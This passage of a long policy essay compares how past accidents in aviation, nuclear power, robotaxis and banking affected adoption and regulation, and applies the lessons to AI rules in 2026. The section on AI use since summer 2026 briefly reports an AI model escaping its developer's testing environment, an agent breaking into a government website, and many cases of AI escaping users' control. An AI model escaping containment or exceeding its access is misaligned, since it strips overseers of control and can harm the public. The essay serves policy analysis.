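Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government laboratory, put a Comet's fuselage in a tank and pumped water in and out to simulate the changes in cabin pressure during a flight. The metal tore open after the equivalent of about 3,000 flights. Repeated pressure changes had caused fatigue cracks around openings in the fuselage, and the wreckage from Elba showed the same kind of damage. Manufacturers everywhere could then design aircraft to prevent this kind of failure.

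Outside the Soviet bloc, no airline carried passengers by jet again until October 1958, when a redesigned Comet and the Boeing 707 both began crossing the Atlantic. Jets were immediately popular with passengers. Boeing eventually sold about 1,000 707s, while de Havilland built little more than 100 Comets of all kinds. De Havilland lost its lead of several years because of the crashes, but Boeing might have overtaken it anyway, since the early Comet had only 36 seats and a short range. World airline traffic kept growing throughout, mostly on propeller planes, so people who were afraid of the Comet could still fly.

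### Nuclear power before and after 1979

Nuclear power is the best example of an accident doing lasting damage to a large industry. In CBS polls, support for building more nuclear plants fell from 69 percent in 1977 to 46 percent just after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. No American utility ordered another reactor for decades.

However, reactor orders had collapsed well before the accident at Three Mile Island. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973, 28 in 1974, four in 1975 and only two in 1978. They had also canceled dozens of earlier orders. Demand for electricity was growing much more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, high interest rates made it expensive to borrow for a project that took ten years, and the cost of building a reactor had more than doubled since 1971, after adjusting for inflation. Without the accident, utilities would probably still have ordered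 few reactors in the 1980s.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island mostly set back plants that were already under construction. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stopped issuing operating licenses for about a year and then required many changes, some to half-built reactors. It also began requiring emergency plans for the areas around plants. The Shoreham plant on Long Island was finished in the 1980s at a cost of more than $5 billion but never operated commercially, largely because the county and state refused to take part in an evacuation plan.

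Utilities kept running the reactors they had and completed dozens more, which is why nuclear output more than doubled between 1980 and 1990. The public backlash affected future investment much more than current use. AI could follow the same pattern. A company can keep using a chatbot through a scandal, but a new data center takes years to build and needs permits from people who may be angry about the scandal.

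Japan went further after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Nuclear plants had supplied more than a quarter of its electricity in 2010, and in 2014 they supplied none. Japan could shut its reactors only because it had other power plants and could import the fuel to run them, at great expense. According to Trout, Fukushima and the 1986 Chernobyl disaster also strengthened antinuclear movements in other countries, including Germany and Switzerland.

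### Airlines after September 2001 and the MAX

American airlines carried a record 65.4 million passengers in August 2001 and didn't match that number in a month until July 2004. Some of the decline would have happened without the September 11 attacks, since a recession had begun in March 2001 and companies were already cutting business travel. The economists Harumi Ito and Darin Lee tried to remove these effects and estimated that the attacks at first reduced demand by more than 30 percent, and that a reduction of about 7 percent persisted for at least the two years or so they studied.

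Fear was only part of the reason people flew less after the September 11 attacks. Garrick Blalock and two other economists estimated that new baggage screening cut passenger numbers by about 6 percent because it made flying slower and less convenient. Many travelers on short routes drove instead, although driving is much more dangerous. But people could not drive overseas, and for most long trips within the United States the alternatives were too slow. Congress created a federal agency to screen passengers, airlines strengthened cockpit doors, and by 2004 more people were flying than before the attacks.

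The 737 MAX crashes had hardly any visible effect on total air travel. Passenger numbers on American airlines rose by about 4 percent in 2019, even though the MAX was grounded for most of the year. Airlines canceled thousands of flights because they were short of planes, and most of the affected travelers took other flights. World traffic grew more slowly than in 2018, but trade disputes and a weaker economy were already slowing it.

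The cost fell mainly on Boeing. Its airliner deliveries dropped from 806 in 2018 to 380 in 2019, and that year it lost more orders than it gained. In polls, many travelers said they would avoid the MAX once it returned. It is hard to know how many did, because it came back during the pandemic, when few people were flying. Airlines evidently weren't very worried. Ryanair ordered 75 more MAXs two weeks after the FAA lifted the grounding. Airlines also had few alternatives, because Airbus, the only other large manufacturer, had sold most of its production for years ahead.

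### Cruise and Waymo

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, partly because officials said the company had not shown them the video of the dragging. Cruise stopped driverless service across the country within days. Its chief executive resigned in November, and the company later admitted filing a false report with federal investigators. General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

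The accident was one of several causes. Cruise was losing billions of dollars a year, and residents and firefighters had complained for months about its cars blocking streets. General Motors blamed growing competition and the cost of expanding. Still, Cruise had been adding cities quickly until October, so the accident and the way the company handled it almost certainly hastened its end.

Riders and officials were able to treat the failure as specific to Cruise. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, kept its permits and gave about ten times as many rides a week in August 2024 as it had in May 2023. Public distrust of the technology barely changed. In surveys by the motorists' association AAA, 68 percent of American drivers said they were afraid of self-driving cars in early 2023, and 66 percent did a year later.

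### What seems to decide the outcome

Six cases can't prove a general rule, particularly since people remember the accidents that changed something. But the accidents with lasting effects have some things in common.

How much a severe accident reduces the use of a technology depends heavily on whether its users have a substitute. Airship passengers could take an ocean liner and, later, an airplane, and utilities could burn coal instead of building reactors, but long-distance travelers had nothing as fast as an airliner. A substitute can also come from within the industry, as when passengers switched from the 737 MAX to an older 737. Similarly, people who lost confidence in one company's AI model could usually switch to another company's. Replacing AI altogether would be harder, especially for a business that had already reorganized its work around it.

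Customers and officials return to a technology more readily if investigators find a specific fault and engineers fix it. This happened with the Comet and the MAX. Nobody established what ignited the *Hindenburg*, though the usual explanation is that a spark of static electricity ignited leaking hydrogen. AI developers might struggle to show that they had fixed a dangerous model, because training that stops a bad behavior in tests may not stop it elsewhere. They could more easily show that they had corrected a faulty permission setting or added a missing safeguard.

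An accident's effect on use also depends on what people blame. After the Comet crashes they blamed one aircraft design, and after the Cruise accident they blamed one company. After Three Mile Island they blamed nuclear power in general, even though the reactor's containment building had held in nearly all the radiation. After an AI accident, people could blame one developer or AI in general. If an attack worked on every major model, no developer could plausibly claim its product was different.

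Finally, someone the public trusts has to be able to say that the danger is over. The FAA had lost much of its credibility over the MAX, and European and Canadian regulators carried out their own reviews before letting the plane fly again. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island stayed shut until 1985 while regulators, courts and local residents argued over whether its owner could run it safely. No government body has comparable authority to declare an AI model safe after an accident, so a suspended model might stay suspended for a long time or return without a proper check.

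In most of these cases, use fell most steeply when a government or the operator stopped the service, and customers leaving by choice had a smaller effect. The main exception is the air travel slump after 2001, though security rules contributed to that too. This pattern qualifies Wooldridge's warning. If an AI disaster sets adoption back, the main cause will probably be decisions by lawmakers, regulators and large business customers in the following months.

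### Why careful firms might want common rules

Companies have a reason to care about each other's safety when their whole industry could take the blame for an accident. Aircraft manufacturers reasoned this way when they asked for federal rules in the 1920s. Trout applies the argument to AI. Customers can judge an industry's reputation more easily than the quality of one company's product, so each company benefits from its rivals' care. But each is also tempted to cut corners, because its rivals will bear most of the damage to the industry's reputation.

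Suppose five AI companies of equal size would together lose $100 billion in future profits if any one of them caused a disaster. Each could spend $500 million a year on a safeguard that cuts its own yearly chance of causing one by 1 percentage point. Each safeguard would save the industry $1 billion a year on average, but only $200 million of that would go to the company that paid for it, so no company would buy it alone. If a rule made all five buy it, each would pay $500 million a year and gain $1 billion, so even a purely selfish company should support the rule.

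A company that already had the safeguard would gain even more, since it would benefit from its rivals' safeguards without spending anything new, so careful firms should favor common rules the most. But the calculation includes only the industry's lost profits. If the same disaster also did $1 trillion of harm to people outside the industry, each company's safeguard would be worth another $10 billion a year to those people, which the companies would have no reason to count. Rules that suit the industry could therefore be much too weak for everyone else.

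Trout describes another problem, which would exist even if every developer were altruistic. Each must judge whether a new model is safe to release, and the most optimistic one will release first. If ten developers each had an independent 5 percent chance of mistaking a dangerous model for a safe one, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one would do so. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Developers can reduce the danger by sharing what they know before release.

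American nuclear operators are the usual model for how an industry can police itself. After Three Mile Island they concluded that they were "hostages of each other", and they founded an institute that inspected plants and put real pressure on its members. Trout reports that when one company resisted, the institute forced out its top executives by leaking damaging information to the government regulator. The regulator's power to revoke licenses and the threat of stricter rules also helped. Bhardwaj's October 2026 opinion article, *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, proposes that AI companies learn from this example.

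The comparison has limits. In the 1980s most nuclear operators were local monopolies, so they could help each other without losing customers, whereas AI developers compete for customers. A shared reputation can also encourage secrecy. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing evidence about both companies began to come out, and Trout says other plant owners pressed them to settle.

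An AI developer might hope to profit from a rival's accident. After Cruise closed, Waymo had one fewer competitor and kept growing. But after plane crashes in Taiwan, rival airlines temporarily lost passengers too. The argument for common rules is therefore strongest for accidents that would make people afraid of AI in general, and developers can't know in advance which accidents those will be.

### AI use since the summer of 2026

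The AI incidents of mid-2026 are a limited test. In July an advanced model escaped its developer's testing environment, and in September Australia's prime minister announced that an OpenAI agent had broken into a public health website, according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern': OpenAI agent hacked Australian public health website, prime minister says* (2026). The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reports that a British monitoring project logged more than 300 cases of AI systems escaping their users' control in July, almost double June's total. The project relies on posts on X, so some of the increase may reflect greater public attention.

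AI adoption did not fall. The Census Bureau regularly asks a representative sample of American businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks:

| Survey period | Share of US businesses using AI |
|---|---|
| November 3 to 16, 2025 | 17.3% |
| Two weeks ending May 3, 2026 | 19.8% |
| September 21 to October 4, 2026 | 24.6% |

The first and last figures come from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, and the middle one from Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026). Use grew about twice as fast in the five months that included the July incidents as in the roughly five and a half months before. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) charted the same survey by company size and found steady growth since February in every group. By October, 40.7 percent of companies with at least 250 employees were using AI.

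Payments data show the same trend. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, tracks American businesses that use the expense-management company Ramp. In October, 56.8 percent of them paid for AI, up 1 percentage point from September, when the rise was slightly smaller. Ramp's customers are clearly keener on AI than the average American company, although FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes the series as covering "all businesses". The series is therefore more useful for spotting a sudden drop than for measuring how common AI is.

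Spending on AI also kept rising, though more slowly. The top 1 percent of businesses spent a median of $7,400 per employee on AI in July (PYMNTS, *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI*, 2026) and $10,200 in October, according to Kharazian. The revenue of nearly 20,000 AI businesses that take payments through Stripe grew at a yearly rate of about 80 percent in the 13 weeks to November 8, down from 140 percent a few months earlier (Tedeschi, *Introducing the Stripe AI Index*, 2026).

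The timing of the slowdown fits the incidents having caused it, but there are more ordinary explanations. Kharazian found that the average price of using AI models fell by 21 percent in one month, and that spending by engineering teams, the biggest buyers, had fallen from its summer highs even though they were using AI more.

The incidents' effect on trust is less clear, because Americans already disliked AI. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five high-quality surveys. The Pew Research Center finished interviews for one of them on June 28, before the July escape. In that survey, 52 percent of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. In 2021, concerned people outnumbered excited ones by only about two to one.

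Only one of Roser's five surveys, an Ipsos poll in October, took place after the summer. In it, 17 percent called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2 percent called it "extremely good". Roser also cites a September poll in which 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports another poll, in which 64 percent held that view. These polls asked different questions from Pew's, so we can't tell from them whether the incidents made people more worried.

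Accidents may not be people's main worry about AI. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026) links rising concern among young Americans to jobs. *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (Johnson, 2026) reports that most voters don't trust the leaders of AI companies to act in society's interests, which is a complaint about people as much as technology.

Distrust of AI and use of it have been rising together for some time. In Pew figures from June, reported in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026), 49 percent of adults used chatbots, up from 33 percent two years earlier, but few expected AI to be good for society. Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found wider use in May, with 65 percent saying they had used a language model in the past week. Both surveys came before the July incidents, so the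 evidence that use kept growing afterwards comes mainly from businesses.

Businesses also did not clearly punish the company responsible for the Australian break-in. In October, the first full month after the announcement, the share of Ramp's customers paying OpenAI stayed at 40.6 percent, while Anthropic's share rose to 44.8 percent. But spending on OpenAI's models grew by 2.1 percent that month, compared with 0.5 percent for Anthropic's. None of the incidents was on the scale of the disasters Wooldridge had in mind, so these figures don't show how customers would react to an incident that killed people.

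## Making rules before a disaster, and keeping them afterwards

By early December 2026, the summer's AI incidents had led to several bills in Congress but no federal law. In other industries, legislators usually write strict safety rules after people have died or lost their savings, and often loosen them once memories fade.

### Why safety laws come late

Legislators can attend to only a few subjects at a time, and a disaster makes its subject a priority. A bill to strengthen American drug law had been stuck in Congress since 1933. In 1937 a company's liquid medicine, made with a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The bill became law the next year.

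The companies that would pay for a rule are also better organized than the people it would protect. Suppose a rule would cost five companies $200 million each and save 300 million people $10 each. The total savings are three times the cost, but each company has good reason to spend a few million dollars on lobbyists to stop the rule, and hardly anyone would write a letter to save $10.

Proof of harm can take years to appear. Asbestos causes cancers that appear decades after exposure, and risky loans look profitable until borrowers stop paying. If a danger causes a disaster once in 50 years on average, there is a better than even chance that 30 years will pass without one. Throughout those years, opponents of a rule can truthfully say that no disaster has happened.

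### Coffee and Romano on laws written in a crisis

In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, the law professor Coffee (2012) argues that crises offer the main chance to pass strong financial rules. (The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was Congress's main response to the financial crisis.) In normal times, investors are too scattered to compete with the banks' lobbyists. After a crash, a few politicians find it worthwhile to organize the public's anger and pass a law. Then the public loses interest, while the lobbyists keep working. Regulators water down the law as they put it into practice and enforce it weakly, and Congress eventually cuts it back. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve".

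Rules against systemic risk are especially vulnerable. Limits on risk can reduce lending and employment, so even the groups that normally speak for investors may side with the banks. Limits on AI development could lose natural supporters in the same way if they seemed to threaten investment or medical research.

Lobbying after 2010 was lopsided. According to *Testimony of Dennis M. Kelleher* (Kelleher, 2025), 93.6 percent of regulators' meetings about the Volcker rule, which bans banks from trading for their own profit, were with industry representatives. This fits Coffee's account, but the figure measures the industry's access rather than its influence, and Kelleher runs Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter rules.

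In *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law*, Romano agrees that crises produce most major financial regulation but thinks this is why so much of it is bad. Voters and the press demand action before anyone knows what went wrong, so legislators adopt proposals that campaigners had already written for other problems.

Romano's main example is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed a series of accounting scandals. It required listed companies to have independent audit committees, although little research suggested that these prevented audit failures. Congress took eight years to exempt even the smallest companies from one of the law's audit requirements. Dodd-Frank called for 400 new rules, and regulators had missed 104 deadlines by its first anniversary.

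Romano wants laws passed in a crisis to expire unless Congress renews them, and she wants regulators to be able to grant exemptions and try out rules on a small scale. As The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate During a Financial Crisis* (2018) describes the plan, Congress would write into each law the criteria for judging whether it had worked, and a panel of independent experts would apply them five or six years later.

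Normally a law's opponents need a majority to repeal it, but if the law has an expiry date, its supporters need a majority to keep it. Coffee would expect those supporters to have drifted away by about five or six years after a crisis. Laws with organized supporters can survive expiry dates, as the terrorism insurance program of 2002 has. But a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025, during a government shutdown, even though businesses wanted Congress to renew it. A compulsory review without automatic expiry would address much of Romano's concern with less risk.

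Both accounts may exaggerate how much depends on crises. Ohlrogge (2022), in *Financial Crises and Legislation*, ranked financial laws by importance, using a method similar to the one search engines use for web pages, and found that major securities laws tended to follow crises but major banking laws did so much less often. Reformers who wait for a crash may therefore miss earlier chances to pass laws.

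Romano's argument is also a reason to write rules early, since legislators who act before a disaster have time to study the problem. If they don't have enough votes to pass the rules, they can still prepare a plan, as Congress did with air traffic control in the 1950s. Such a plan is dangerous only if it doesn't fit the cause of the disaster, which was Romano's complaint about Sarbanes-Oxley.

### After oil spills and reactor accidents

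*Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), the closing chapter of *Policy Shock*, examines how governments change their rules after a crisis. It notes that some shocks, perhaps including Hurricane Katrina, bring little regulatory change, and that some reforms, such as the 1990 American program that reduced acid rain, happen without a shock.

The book covers oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises in the United States, Europe and Japan. It finds that responses range from gestures that disguise inaction to new incentives, disclosure rules, stricter standards and reorganized agencies.

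Congress responded differently to two American oil spills. In 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska, and within 17 months Congress passed a law that phased in double hulls and increased shipowners' liability. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded, killing 11 workers and causing a much larger spill, but Congress passed no comparable safety law. The Interior Department broke up the agency that had both collected money from oil companies and policed their safety, a conflict much like the one in the Aeronautics Branch in the 1920s. It also tightened its rules for wells, then relaxed some of them in 2019.

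Balleisen and colleagues mostly chose crises that led to new rules, so we can't use their cases to estimate how often crises do so. The book's most useful advice is to set up expert investigative agencies before they are needed. Legislators who want to act quickly would then be more likely to know what they are trying to fix.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Dodd-Frank required stricter standards for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The Roosevelt Institute's *How 2018 Regulatory Rollbacks Set the Stage for the Silicon Valley Bank* describes how midsize banks pressed for relief from these standards as memories of 2008 faded. In 2015 Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), asked senators to raise the threshold, arguing that banks like his posed no danger to the financial system.

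In 2018 Congress raised the threshold for stricter standards to $250 billion in assets, with votes from both parties. The Federal Reserve could still apply those standards to banks with more than $100 billion. In 2019 the Fed sorted large banks into tiers and set the lightest requirements for banks like Silicon Valley Bank.

SVB's assets grew from $57 billion at the end of 2018 to $211 billion three years later, as technology start-ups deposited the money they had raised from investors. The bank put much of this into long-term, government-backed bonds while interest rates were close to zero. Such bonds are very likely to be repaid, but they lose value when rates rise. A $100 ten-year bond that pays 1.5 percent a year is worth about $80 once new bonds pay 4 percent.

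The Fed raised interest rates quickly in 2022. By the end of that year, SVB's bonds were worth almost $18 billion less than it had paid for them, and the bank had only $16 billion of shareholders' equity. Accounting rules let it leave most of the loss out of its reported capital because it planned to hold those bonds until they matured. It could hold them only if its customers left their money in the bank, and about 94 percent of its deposits were above the limit for federal insurance.

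On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of bonds at a loss and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked to withdraw another $100 billion on March 10, when regulators closed the bank. That weekend the government guaranteed all the bank's deposits. The failure cost the deposit insurance fund roughly $20 billion, which other banks had to replace.

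### How much the 2018 law mattered

Seven weeks after SVB failed, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review led by Michael Barr. The Fed blamed both SVB's managers and its own supervisors, who had not fully understood how weak the bank was and had not done enough about the weaknesses they found. SVB had 31 open warnings from supervisors when it collapsed.

In its chapter on regulation, the Federal Reserve compared the rules that applied to SVB with those it would have faced without the changes of 2018 and 2019:

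| | Rules in early 2023 | Without the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity coverage ratio | Did not apply | Full requirement, which SVB would have missed by about $14 billion in February 2023 |
| Losses on bonds the bank might sell | Left out of capital | Counted, which would have lowered the core capital ratio from 12.1% to 10.4% |
| First stress test by the Fed | 2024 | 2020, then every year |
| Stress tests run by the bank itself | Not required after 2018 | Twice a year |
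| Resolution plan for the whole group | Not required | From 2019 |

Randal Quarles, who ran bank supervision at the Fed when it relaxed the rules, called Barr's findings "not just loopy but obviously loopy", according to American Banker's *Quarles issues stark warnings to Fed in wake of bank failures*. He pointed out that SVB had plenty of liquid assets. *Tailoring Liquidity Rules Did Not Cause the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* (Russo, 2023), a report by the Republican chief economist of Congress's Joint Economic Committee, argues that the old liquidity rules would not have prepared the bank for such a run.

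The Fed's own figures support Russo on this. A ratio of 83 percent and a shortfall of $14 billion imply that the full rule would have prepared SVB for roughly $80 billion of net outflows over 30 days, whereas customers tried to withdraw $142 billion in two days.

Other old rules would also have missed the main danger, the $15 billion of losses on bonds SVB planned to keep. They would have made the bank count only the losses on bonds it might sell ($2.5 billion before tax). The Fed's annual stress tests would not have helped much either, because their main scenarios left out a sharp rise in interest rates. American Action Forum's *Biden Regulatory Rollback Would Not Prevent Another SVB* reports that even Daniel Tarullo, who oversaw bank regulation at the Fed under President Obama, has said that undoing the 2018 changes would not have prevented the collapse.

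The stricter rules might still have made the run less likely to start. By the Fed's estimates, SVB would have failed the full liquidity test at the end of every month from March 2022, and in September its ratio would have been 73 percent. It would have had to publish the ratio every quarter. The embarrassment might have led managers to fix the problem in time, or a smaller panic might have forced them to. The Fed wrote in its review, quoted in Reg Report's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023), that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

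People also disagree about how the law affected supervisors. Its sponsors say the Fed could have made SVB meet the liquidity rule anyway. Todd Phillips of the Roosevelt Institute replied that Congress had set off a "vibe shift" toward softer supervision, as HuffPost reported. Both could be right, since a regulator with the power to impose a rule on a bank may be reluctant to use it when Congress has just relaxed that rule.

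In 2026 the Fed commissioned another review, from the consulting firm Starling. *Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings* (Bowman, 2026) presented the first results in September. Supervisors "knew, or should have known" about the risks a year before SVB's collapse, according to *Regulatory risk aversion contributed to SVB failure* (2026). Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, points out that these results mostly reassess three earlier government reviews.

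Michelle Bowman voted for the 2019 changes. In a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2026), senators complained that Starling also appeared to have close ties to Quarles. Barr's review had a similar weakness, since he favored tougher rules and was in charge of supervision when SVB failed. But both reviews found that supervisors saw, or could have seen, the danger and didn't make the bank deal with it. On the present evidence, the 2018 law probably made the failure somewhat more likely but was not its main cause.

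### Bank rules since 2025

American regulators have loosened several other rules since then. In November 2025 they relaxed a leverage requirement for the largest banks, which reduced the capital required of those banks' main subsidiaries by more than $200 billion. The capital required of each banking group as a whole fell much less, by under 2 percent on average. The Fed's stress test reforms followed in September 2026.

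The Fed is also finishing the last part of Basel III. The version it proposed in March 2026 would cut capital requirements by about 5 percent, while an earlier version might have raised them by 20 percent, according to the Chinese news report *美联储放宽大型银行资本规则 银行业获重大胜利* (中财网, 2026). Bowman told Congress in December that the rules were nearly ready.

These changes fit Coffee's curve, but a rule can also be loosened because it was wrong. For example, the leverage requirement may have discouraged banks from trading government bonds in March 2020. Coffee accepts that laws passed after a crisis often have flaws, though he thinks the industry gets those flaws removed quickly. The largest banks still have much more capital than they had in 2007, so the rules have been only partly weakened.

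Size thresholds are a simpler case. *Fed to move tailored-capital goalposts soon, says Bowman* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that banks want the thresholds to rise with the economy, and *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (EconoTimes, 2026) says the Fed is considering adjusting some of its dollar thresholds every five years. Regular adjustments could be better than leaving changes to lobbyists. If Dodd-Frank's $50 billion threshold had grown with the economy, it would have reached about $70 billion by 2018, when it was instead raised to $250 billion, and SVB would have passed it by 2020.

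### The dilemma of early rules

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a problem with regulating technology. A new technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

The standard example of a misdirected early rule is the requirement that a man with a red flag walk ahead of the first cars. *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (American Enterprise Institute, 2024) argues that lawmakers were thinking of runaway horses, and that the rule delayed the benefits of faster travel and gave pedestrians a false sense of security.

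In Britain, however, Parliament wrote the flag rule in 1865 for heavy steam vehicles, about 20 years before the first practical gasoline car. The rule also applied to the new cars, and Parliament did not exempt light vehicles until 1896. A compulsory review of the rule would have helped more than waiting to write it.

The EU's AI Act is a better example. The European Commission's 2021 proposal focused on particular uses of AI, such as hiring. ChatGPT came out less than two years later, in November 2022, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models at the last minute, as Hadfield (2026) recounts in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*.

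### The case for waiting

An early rule can miss its target, and it can also protect established companies. Suppose complying with an AI law costs $20 million a year. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a developer that takes in $20 billion, but 20 percent for a start-up that takes in $100 million. Legislators can exempt small companies, but an exempt company can quickly grow too large for lighter rules, as SVB did.

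Critics of early AI rules also point to nuclear power. In 2012 American regulators approved construction of new reactors for the first time since 1978. The two reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, opened about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate. Meanwhile, the country burned a lot of coal, which causes far more deaths than nuclear power for the same amount of electricity. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths worldwide by replacing fossil fuels. If excessive caution stopped utilities from building reactors, it also caused deaths.

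It is hard to say how much regulation contributed to this. Reactor orders had already collapsed before the rules tightened in 1979. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that the cost of a reactor's containment building had more than doubled since 1976, and that safety rules explained only part of the increase. The nuclear example is still a fair warning about making rules based on the deaths a technology causes without considering those it prevents.

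In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and AI to transform society, but they think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organizations can change. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. They call for institutional reform and describe societal resilience as the most neglected defense.

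Resilience means making society better able to withstand harm, wherever it comes from. A hospital with tested offline backups can recover from a cyberattack whether the attacker used an American AI model, a Chinese one or none. This avoids much of Collingridge's dilemma, because nobody has to predict which model will be dangerous. It also protects against published models, which no regulator can recall.

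However, resilience doesn't make developers pay for the risks they create. Hospitals and taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and developers might take less care if their potential victims were better protected. Slow adoption offers little protection against a model that escapes from its developer's computers, since that can happen before the model has any customers. Resilience is therefore worth spending money on now, but it does little to justify delaying rules for developers.

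### Harm that nobody can undo

The benefit of waiting depends on how much regulators would learn and what might go wrong in the meantime. Suppose a testing rule would cost $10 billion over the next year and halve the chance of an accident causing $1 trillion of harm. The rule is worth having this year if the chance of such an accident without it is above 2 percent. Below that, waiting would be cheaper, especially if another year of evidence would produce a much better rule.

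People who want early rules argue that Congress can repeal a bad law, but it can't bring back the victims of an engineered virus or recall a model that has copied itself around the world. However, Romano's examples show that Congress can take many years to repair a bad law, and rules can also do irreversible harm, such as deaths caused by delaying a useful medicine. The case for acting early is strongest for rules that prevent very large harms and delay few benefits, such as requirements for better security for model weights.

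Rapid AI development makes both sides of Collingridge's dilemma worse. A rule may be out of date within a year, but waiting a year may make it harder to introduce one, because businesses are rebuilding their work around current models. New rules also take time to come into force. Silicon Valley Bank failed about a year before its first stress test was due, and the test was that late mostly because regulators had given the bank a long transition period.

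### Powers, triggers and expiry dates

Governments can create powers that officials use only if they need to, instead of writing detailed rules now or doing nothing until a disaster. Under the drug law of 1938, for example, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In 1960 a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide, and Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept asking for more evidence that it was safe.

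By late 1961, doctors abroad had linked thalidomide to severe birth defects. It harmed around 10,000 babies worldwide but only a small number in the United States, where the company had given samples to doctors. The legislators of 1938 did not know about thalidomide, but they had given a regulator the job of checking new drugs and the power to reject them.

Hadfield proposes something similar for AI, starting with a register. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how large their most advanced models were, what data they had used, what tests they had run and what dangers they knew of. They would not have to meet any safety standard at first. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, just as employers check that a worker may legally take a job. If officials found a serious danger, they could suspend the registration, and customers would legally have to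 stop using the model.

This works only if buyers can check a model's status continually, perhaps each time their software calls it. Criminals would not check, but the government would already have a list of models, a staff who understood them and a way to act within hours. The July text of the FRONTIER Act also included an emergency power to suspend a model for a limited period, which officials could renew only after making a new finding of danger.

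A trigger brings in a stricter rule automatically when something measurable happens. Legislators can agree on it before anyone knows which company it will affect, which should weaken the lobbying. But a trigger can fail if the rule takes effect too late or is too weak. Silicon Valley Bank passed a funding threshold in December 2022 that brought it under a reduced liquidity rule, but it would not have had to comply until the last quarter of 2023. The rule was also so mild that the bank would have met it just before the run, with about 102 percent of the required liquidity. For AI, a useful trigger might be a test result showing, for example, that a model could give real help with a biological weapon. Every developer of a similarly capable model might then have 30 days to add specified safeguards.

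Expiry dates make more sense for a law's technical details than for the duties and powers it creates. The computing threshold that defines a frontier model and particular tests will go out of date, so a law could make them lapse after two years unless the regulator renewed them. The duty to report incidents and the power to stop a dangerous model could be permanent. This would address Romano's worry about obsolete rules without giving lobbyists a date on which the whole law might expire.

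Starting with reporting alone is the most cautious option, and it would produce some of the evidence that people who favor waiting say they need. But it isn't enough. Before the run on Silicon Valley Bank, the Fed had received monthly data on the bank's liquidity for more than a year and had issued 31 warnings that the bank had not resolved. A reporting law should therefore specify who has to respond to a serious report, and by when.

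### What moved AI law in 2026

The July escape sped up legislation that was already under way. Members of Congress had released a long discussion draft in early June, and they introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later, the same week the public was learning about the escape. As with the aviation laws of 1938 and 1958, a proposal already existed when the incident happened. Unlike the crashes that preceded those laws, the escape killed nobody, and the bill did not become law.

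The November elections may matter more. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and will take control in January 2027. According to the law firm WilmerHale, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that voters blame on data centers, and children's use of chatbots. Voters also sided against data centers in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures CNBC counted. An analysis in the newsletter Transformer concluded that AI decided few races, but campaign groups favoring AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly.

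Voters can see most of these harms for themselves, for example in their monthly electricity bills, while a catastrophe that hasn't happened has no victims to organize. Anger over the visible harms could help to pass strict rules on catastrophic risk, because politicians can put several subjects in one bill. It could also lead only to limits on data centers and chatbots, without addressing the larger dangers. Transformer wrote that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but President Trump would still have to sign it, and in September he chose voluntary standards.

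Rules made before a disaster can easily be delayed, as the EU's AI Act shows. The EU passed the Act in 2024 and began postponing parts of it before they took effect. An amendment in force since July 2026 delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission's main reason was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready, which is a real problem with regulating a new technology.

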